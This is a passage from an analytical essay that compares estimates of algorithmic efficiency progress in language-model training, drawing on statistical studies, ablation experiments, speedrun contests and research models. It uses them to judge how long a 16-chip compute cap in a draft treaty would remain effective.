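The most detailed criticism came from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study. He argued that the result was due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. In his view, their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like rapid progress.

Scher had already tested for this by leaving out one model at a time, finding the new set of models that used the least compute, and refitting the line. At a score of 30, the rate stayed between 14× and 26× a year whichever model he left out. At a score of 10, where the line is fitted to three models, it ranged from 1.2× to 10 million× a year. After Shah's comment, he also removed both suspect models from the whole analysis. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at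 16×.

Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong. But he thought the drop to 44× was large for two models, and he saw the very wide spread between levels as the main reason to distrust the method. He would prefer one rate for catching up with inefficient models and another for efficient ones. Even so, he agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress, and this agreement between critics matters more than the exact value of either average.

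The method is also vulnerable to errors in the compute estimates. It selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so any model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few such mistakes, which he then corrected. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which concerns image recognition, reports that estimates of this type can also vary about tenfold with the test and the score chosen. Harder targets give faster rates, because an early model might need almost unlimited compute to reach today's best scores.

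#### Tuning to the tests

Developers increasingly train models for well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Both make new, small models look more capable than they are. The index Scher used also includes tasks such as operating software tools, which almost nobody trained models for in 2023, so it probably understates what the older models could do.

*Rosetta Stone* tries to measure the effect of tuning by comparing tests on which leading developers had published scores with tests on which none had, using only tests created since 2024. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 9 tests in one group and 10 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about tuning before 2024.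 Tuning probably inflates the fast estimates somewhat, but on this evidence it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 3× and 16×.

#### Moving the cost from training to running

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This improves their scores without much extra training compute, but it makes them more expensive to run. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model produced about 60 million tokens (short pieces of text) to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. The newer model was eleven times cheaper to train, but at the prices Scher considered most representative, running it on the tests cost about $38, roughly eleven times the $3.40 for the older model.

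Not all of the saving came from this exchange, since the two models performed about equally well without the later fine-tuning, despite the difference in compute. But reasoning is probably a large one-off gain. Epoch AI estimates it at roughly 10× for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, and a gain that large within a two-year window greatly raises the yearly rate.

Scher doesn't think the running cost matters much for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which a model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost does matter for the hardest tasks a model can manage. Scher's argument is stronger for a training-compute threshold, because the threshold doesn't count inference. The cost would matter much more to a small group that has to run its model on the same few chips.

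### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each made a forecast that could have tested the fast estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and Shah forecast the smallest amount of training compute that any model would use to reach 65 within a year. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

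Scher's figure is about what 16 H100s supply in a year. His institute's draft treaty exempts a cluster of that size, so he was in effect predicting that an exempt cluster could soon train in one year a model that would have taken it 19 years with 2025 methods. On Shah's figure, it would take 18 months. If requirements had instead fallen 2.7× a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found, the answer would be 1.4 × 10^24, which is inside Scher's interval but outside Shah's.

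The deadline has passed, and no one appears to have published the outcome of either forecast. Scher expected the mix of tests in the index to change, and Shah made his forecast on the assumption that the index would behave predictably. If the mix has changed, a score of 65 is no longer equivalent to a 65 in 2025. To settle the forecasts, someone would then have to run the 2025 version of the tests on the small models released since and find a credible compute estimate for each.

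### Anson Ho's synthesis and newer evidence

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the published estimates of algorithmic progress, including his own, and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This counts all training compute, including post-training. He admits that his guess could change from one day to the next. He argues for a rate of several times a year because different approaches all allow it and individual examples support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which he converts to 2× to 5× a year.

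The table shows how long the 16-chip limit would last at each estimated rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Years the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2012 to 2023) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 6.3 (3.4 to 10.7) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6× (1× to 50×) | 3.5 (1.6 to indefinite) |
| Scher, median across levels | 16× | 2.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57× | 1.5 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.1 (1.2 to 9.0) |
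| Anson Ho, overall judgement | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.7 (1.6 to 9.0) |

Ho also doubts that the fast rates measure a steady flow of new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including data that stronger models produced. The rest may come from a few improvements whose benefit grew as developers used more compute. Controlled training experiments support that second explanation, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites such evidence to argue against treating all unexplained gains as algorithmic progress that works at any scale. If so, rates from years of rapid scaling would overstate how quickly people under a compute limit could improve.

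Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide the strongest recent evidence for slower progress. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate, for six tests, the highest score that models could normally reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. It held on four of the six tests, with an error below 2%, but kept moving up in mathematical reasoning. If compute requirements were falling 10× a year for every skill, the old boundaries should have failed quickly. Part of the stability could come from tests on which good models already score near the maximum, and mathematics may be a better guide to abilities that are still developing. Even so, the result suggests that a single value of r hides large differences between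 skills.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer figure of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×, pooled from four sources. The main source measures the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test. Training estimates supplement it, so the figure is only indirect evidence about training. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

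AI systems now help with AI research, which could make all of these historical rates too low, but public evidence does not yet show this. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined efficiency records for training a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10). Language models contributed to some recent records in both, but the pace of improvement did not clearly change, which METR finds puzzling. Results inside the large laboratories could differ.

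### What developers do not disclose

Policy documents still rely on the older studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) bases its estimate of 2× to 6× a year on a 2024 study, and Barnett's range of 3× to 60×, published in August 2026, combines Ho's work with Scher's. One reason is that newer models are harder to include. Developers of the leading proprietary models often don't publish their training compute, so analysts either leave those models out or make a rough guess.

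The gaps in the data affect the estimated rate of progress as well as the sample size. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, but Scher had no reliable compute figure for it and had to start the trend line with Grok 3. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the compute needed to reach that level fell more slowly than he estimated. Shah expects missing proprietary models to have the opposite effect in most cases, making progress look slower than it was. Neither can show which effect is larger without the missing figures.

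Post-training is an even bigger gap. Scher left out post-training compute because he believed it was less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of his models, though he knew Grok 4 was an exception. Anson Ho says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. As developers shift more of their training to post-training, a study that includes only pre-training compute will count some of the gains from the extra post-training compute as greater efficiency.

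## Controlled training experiments

Released models differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which change made one better than another. Researchers can find out by training models themselves and changing only one thing at a time. Most estimates of progress from these experiments are lower than those from the statistical studies, at about 1.3× to 2.1× a year. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they use tiny models, and researchers disagree about how well small models predict results in large ones.

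Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite that result and try to explain the much larger 22,000-fold saving for language models implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to released models.

### Undoing improvements one at a time

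The team describe each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method takes C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method takes C/f, the gain is f, so a gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. They write the gain as f(C) because a change may save proportionally more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

The experiments began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. In each test, called an ablation, one modern component was swapped for an older one to measure how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalising the numbers that enter each layer's computation instead of those that leave it. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave 1.67×, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×,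 and a newer activation function gave 1.17×.

These gains overlap, so multiplying them exaggerates the total. When the team undid four changes at once, the model needed only 1.33× as much compute, although the separate results multiply to 3.55×. The team also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard language-model design before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The transformer needed 7.9× less compute, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×.

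Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components work best alongside others from the same period, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than in one from its own period. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×, while the fitted curves give 1.33× and 7.9×, but either way the combined gain is smaller than the product.

For changes they did not test, the team used published estimates of about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The tested and untested changes together come to about 76×, 290 times smaller than the 22,000× from the statistical trend.

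### A gap that widens with scale

The ablations covered only one very small scale, around 10^15 FLOP. To find out whether the gains grow, the team trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss L as the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute C:

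transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

A tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. The team put this ratio at 7.9 for a loss of 5.3, 29 for a loss of 4.4 and about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

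The switch to transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, while most later refinements save a similar proportion of compute at any scale. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

The team found one other scale-dependent change, a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in the Chinchilla study, that the model and the dataset should grow in equal proportion. The older advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that puts the compute saving from the correction at 1.2× for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 9× at 2 × 10^23. They caution that nobody knows how many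 developers had followed the older advice.

The team then extended all of this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the trend among notable models in 2023:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400 (3,360 before rounding)

The first factor is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the second is the Chinchilla correction, and the third covers changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Because the factors multiply, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the switch to transformers alone makes up 72%.

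A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 equals 2.1× a year. This is below the 2.8× a year that the team cite from Ho and colleagues, which uses a halving time rounded to 8 months. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, many small innovations outside the study or errors in the extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, gives higher figures of more than 20,000× in total and 2.23× a year. Those figures come from an earlier version of the paper and a larger amount of compute.

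### How much a small developer gains

If most progress came from changes that help most at large scale, small developers gained much less than the average. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20× over the whole period, or 1.3× a year. If chip performance doubles every two years, hardware improves faster than that, by 32× in a decade.

The cluster that the draft treaty exempts, sixteen H100s, supplies 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, about 15 times the amount behind the 3,360-fold estimate. That is large enough for its owner to get most of the transformer's benefit already. Scale dependence would matter in comparing that owner with a leading laboratory, and the earlier calculations of how long a limit lasts depend on that comparison.

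Suppose a new algorithm reduces the compute needed by a factor of 500 for a laboratory training with 10^26 FLOP, and its savings grow with scale as they did in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the savings were the same at every scale, the 16-chip owner could immediately match a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP. With the measured exponents, the owner saves a factor of only about 45 and is still short by a factor of 11.

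The measured rate also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year. Compared with LSTMs, efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind at each larger scale. Compared with ordinary transformers, the design is 2× more efficient from the start, and that advantage doesn't grow. Someone who already trains transformers and is evading a limit with a fixed set of chips would get none of the 63% annual improvement.

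### How far the small runs can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends a fitted line across five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the result changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% wider or narrower. When they kept the lines fixed to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, or 1.3× to 3.8× a year. The yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total, but even in the narrower range, the 16-chip limit would last 11 years at the slowest rate and six and a half at the fastest.

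The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and accepts that better tuning could narrow the gap. In other work, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs at modelling speech, but several studies of other architectures found little difference in how they scale.

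All the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about methods for handling long documents. They also kept the dataset fixed and left out post-training and everything discovered after 2023, so their total is a poor guide to recent progress. In its review, Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

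### Is it mostly the data?

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the AI progress not explained by growth in compute comes from better data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter those pages heavily and add text written by stronger models, often aimed at the tasks the developers care about. They also buy training data from companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

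An experiment by Patel and Han, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), supports him at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on different combinations of data and recipe, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. As in the ablations, the combined gain is far below the product of the separate gains, which here is 44×.

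Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply the split to large models. A small model benefits from careful filtering because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Many changes in method also exist to prevent problems that arise in enormous training runs but never in small ones. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020s collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 data, probably because that material doesn't help with everyday multiple-choice questions.

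Better data may therefore favour small developers, unlike the transformer, which favoured large ones. Anyone evading a compute limit can download the filtered collections without having to do the filtering themselves.

Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, thinks that much of the apparent gain from better data comes from using data better. OpenAI is believed to have trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. Later developers matched its scores on one test with between a third and a tenth as many tokens, but they also used a larger dataset and avoided the repetition. He suspects that, for the same quantity of text, higher quality accounts for only a 2× to 4× gain. If so, part of the improvement came from a one-time correction in how developers used data.

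Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can save much more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so distillation helps followers but not whoever reaches a capability first.

### Training GPT-2 again

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year, according to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week, at about $8 an hour each, for a total of roughly $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy reported that nanochat, his open-source training code, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73.

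The 2.5× is a fall in cost, so it includes cheaper chips. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), offers a rough split of the 600-fold reduction:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Code that uses the chips more fully | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes presents these factors only as a plausible story and did not measure them. He says he is far from expert and has never trained a language model. He bases the hardware factor on a 30% yearly improvement in computing per dollar. Hans Gundlach gets about 11× for hardware by 2024, but he assumes the H100 runs at twice its usual 16-bit speed. With the usual speed, his method gives about 5.5×, close to Byrnes's figure.

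Training-compute thresholds count operations, and only better algorithms and data reduce that number. In Byrnes's breakdown, their combined effect is 40×, or 1.7× a year. A rough count gives a similar rate. GPT-2 has 1.6 billion parameters and, by Karpathy's account, was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which implies 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running for 3.04 hours at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 28 times less. That is a reduction of 1.6× a year, although Gundlach thinks the GPT-2 estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

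The split of the 40× between algorithms and data is harder to check. Byrnes attributes the larger share to data because nanochat trains on educational web pages, while GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit, and the 22 tests measure knowledge and reasoning. Data's share would probably have been smaller if the target had been based on prediction error. One reader objected that Byrnes's essay overlooked dozens of newer techniques, including some in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In response, Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since 2018 to a factor of up to 10, excluding the transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it.

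Progress sped up once people began competing on this target. nanochat's leaderboard shows the time falling from 3.04 hours to 2.76 within a week. By 14 March 2026 it had fallen to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 cost. The improvements included a new dataset, 8-bit arithmetic and settings apparently found by an automated search.

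### The nanoGPT speedrun

An older contest keeps the data fixed, which isolates the effect of the methods. In the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as they can on eight H100s. The first record, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the best run took 1.43 minutes.

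The record has continued to fall, in smaller steps. On 27 May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous record. In June, a group called Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). The drop from 45 minutes to 77.34 seconds is a 35-fold improvement in 25 months, or about 5.5× a year.

That rate is misleading because the starting code was behind the state of the art. METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Contributors gained 6.7× by importing existing techniques, 3.0× by adapting them and only 1.6× by inventing new ones. New techniques alone account for about 1.3× a year. METR also reports two separate analyses that both find FLOP efficiency has grown by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year since 2019.

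Most of the individual gains were small. For one stretch of 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. AI systems have made little further progress by search alone. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two coding agents work for two weeks on a related contest scored by the number of training steps. After about 10,000 runs, the agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement.

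A contest on one small target can show how far skilled people can reduce the compute needed to reach a known result, and the public records let anyone check which change did what. But success on a small target doesn't establish that the same tricks work in a model a thousand times larger. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of them probably won't. Others have, such as Muon, an optimizer from the contest that was used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The records also omit failed ideas, and contestants may have tuned their code to this particular target.

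### Why these rates are lower

The table converts the experimental rates into the life of the 16-chip limit, which fails after a 500-fold fall in compute requirements.

| Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Years the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 11.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1× | 8.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3× | 23 |
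| Patel and Han, data and recipes | 1.57× | 14 |
| nanochat, with Byrnes's guesses for algorithms and data | 1.7× | 12 |

These results differ from those of the statistical studies partly because the statistical studies can count growth in compute as progress in methods. Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the scale. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, a study that compared the new models with old LSTMs would report tenfold algorithmic progress since 2018, even though the algorithms had not changed. A reader replied that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, which in principle lets them separate the effect of scale from that of time, although scale grew over time.

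The experiments also leave out real gains, because they rely on public methods and exclude the training that turns a raw model into one that reasons at length. Patel and Han chose a representative recipe for each year, whereas Scher's statistical estimate follows whichever model used the least compute to reach a given score. So the fastest statistical rates cover a wider set of improvements and give more weight to the most efficient developers.

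These omissions are large. The two Qwen models that Scher compared differ elevenfold in training compute and came out seven and a half months apart. At 1.57× a year, a saving of that size would take more than five years. Reasoning, distillation and data aimed at particular tasks probably account for much of the difference, and a follower who can copy from stronger models can use all three. The slower experimental rates are a better starting point for a developer with fixed compute and no stronger model to learn from. They are probably still too low, because such a developer could train a model to reason without outside help.

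## Whether efficiency keeps improving once compute is restricted

All the rates in the last two sections come from years when developers could buy more chips each year. Researchers used those chips to test new ideas, and leading developers used them to train models that followers learned from. A cap would restrict both the testing and the training, so r might fall. No one has tried a worldwide cap, so the evidence is indirect.

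### What 36 innovations cost to develop

One approach is to ask which past discoveries a cap would have prevented. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett did this for 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also noted the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight P100s, older Nvidia chips that together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

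A cap at GPT-2's training compute, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would limiting each research group to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, which a short test can confirm. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, which divides a model's memory across a cluster, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

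Most of the innovations that took little compute are old, though. In Barnett's data, 15 of the 22 innovations published before 2023 took less than 10^21 FLOP. Only three of the 14 published since then did, and all three are ways of spreading training over many chips. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the compute used rose about 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress.

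A small cluster could run even the recent experiments, given enough time. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty exempts supply 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, more than the published experiments took for 35 of the 36 innovations. But repeating one of the larger projects would use most of that year's compute and leave little for training the final model.

Barnett's totals understate the compute used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. However, researchers short of compute would probably waste less of it by stopping unpromising runs early and choosing ideas that need less compute to test. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his catalogue excludes post-training and whatever companies such as OpenAI keep secret, and both may take more compute to develop.

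### Advances that pay off only at scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate how much compute each algorithmic advance saves, whereas a simple count would give a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. They separate advances that help at any scale from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly large models. The compute-dependent advances save the most, with estimates of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models. Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which help at any scale, save only about 1.7× each. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would hold back the most valuable discoveries while smaller ones continued.

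They tested part of this on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for the same number of steps with and without a given change, and compared how many steps each run took to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
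| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster code) | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two rows are compute-dependent changes to how a transformer relates tokens to one another, and their gains do grow with model size. But the changes that supposedly help equally at any scale lost almost half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size, which would favour small developers. These numbers are weak evidence because training stopped well short of completion. They are also inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified design, yet their reported gains are below 1.

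An advance that depends on scale can still be visible far below any proposed cap. The estimate of at least a 20× gain from the transformer comes from a translation model trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak would perform in about nine minutes. The benefits of mixture-of-experts models are harder to see at small scale, because Sanderson and colleagues think the largest ones appear above 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the most that the same 16 H100s could perform in a year.

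Some methods could remain undiscovered under a cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves 2× compute at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25. Researchers would have to test it at many scales to learn that the savings grow. People who obey the cap lose little by not knowing, because they can't train at 10^25 FLOP anyway. A government that later broke the cap would have to do the testing then, which would delay it somewhat.

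### If experiments are the bottleneck

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect restrictions to slow algorithmic progress much more than Barnett does. They adapt a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computing power researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much more computing power speeds up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

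They use this to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. Systems would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if past growth continued.

A cap on chips would be more severe than that slowdown because E might stop growing altogether. In that case the equation gives

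A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where A starts at 1 and g is its initial growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate recent algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×, which makes g about 1.27. The 500-fold fall in requirements that the 16-chip owner needs would then take 34 years if β is 0.5 and nearly 400 years if β is 1. If β is close to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find, it would take only 4.9 years.

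Barnett disagrees with Whitfill and colleagues because they make different assumptions about what produces ideas. Barnett's count implies that people would have had the same ideas with fewer chips, provided the published experiments fitted under the cap. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power is the only input that limits research, so in their model fewer experiments mean fewer discoveries, however small each experiment is. They made this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they call it contestable.

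In an appendix, they add researchers to the model. Using estimates for OpenAI, they give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and computing power one-third, with λ/β at 0.95 and staff growing 1.6× a year. With those values and no growth in compute, efficiency would still improve in the long run by

1.6^(0.95 × 0.67) ≈ 1.35× a year

That is slow, but it would close the 500-fold gap in about 21 years. A cap could plausibly also stop the growth in staff, because the same investment pays for compute and staff. Progress would then keep slowing, as in the equation with constant E.

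Past data can't show which assumption is right, because compute, staff and efficiency all grew together. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizon rises steadily with training compute within two families of models, but they note that other theories predict the same pattern.

Commenters on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, an essay about image-recognition trends, had a similar argument. One pointed out that the team behind DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo tried about 17 configurations before one worked, and might not have started if each had cost twice as much. Another thought that most clever ideas of the past decade would never have appeared if computers had stayed as they were in 2011. A third replied that research needs many small runs, which most proposed chip restrictions would still allow. That reply works for a training-compute threshold, which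 limits the size of a run but not the number of runs, but it is much weaker for a limit on how many chips anyone may own.

### A contest on fixed hardware

The nanoGPT speedrun comes closest to a test, since every entry must train on the same eight H100s. Participants cut the training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, or about 2× a year (METR, 2026). For its study of what the contest cost participants, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They said that participants mostly experimented on a single H100 or a free online service and used all eight only for final tests.

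METR estimates that the records since May 2024 took about 1,650 hours of work, roughly what one person works in a year. This excludes the research that contributors borrowed and much of the time they spent thinking, so the true figure could be far higher. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, and this barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In terms of the equation above, β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and a twofold improvement is weak evidence for predicting a 500-fold one.

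The contest also benefited from outside research. Three of the six records that the interviewees described in detail came from published papers, whose authors had no compute cap. A worldwide limit would also slow that research.

### Distillation and the supply of teachers

A cap could also slow progress by leaving followers without better models to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Each example contains more information than ordinary text because it can include the probability the teacher assigned to every possible answer. DistilBERT, an early case, nearly matched its teacher with 40% fewer parameters and about 33 times less training compute.

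Anson Ho points out in his review for Epoch AI that when a small model is distilled from a larger one, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model. A study of released models therefore records the effect of the larger model's training compute as a gain in efficiency. Byrnes makes a similar point about running costs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks the cost of running a model of given ability falls about 3× a year mainly because developers distil ever-better frontier models into smaller ones. If so, part of the measured rate of improvement depends on someone continuing to train bigger models.

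A worldwide halt would prevent developers from training stronger models to distill from. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the abilities of existing models with less compute, but it doesn't give anyone abilities beyond those.

A halt doesn't remove models that already exist, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it as a teacher to train new ones. If an open-weight or stolen model already has the dangerous ability, a saving as large as DistilBERT's would shrink the 500-fold gap to 15-fold. That reduction equals about five years of progress at 2× a year, or just over three at 3×. DistilBERT is a small, old model and its saving may not carry over to current ones, but the calculation shows why the best published model at the start of a halt matters so much.

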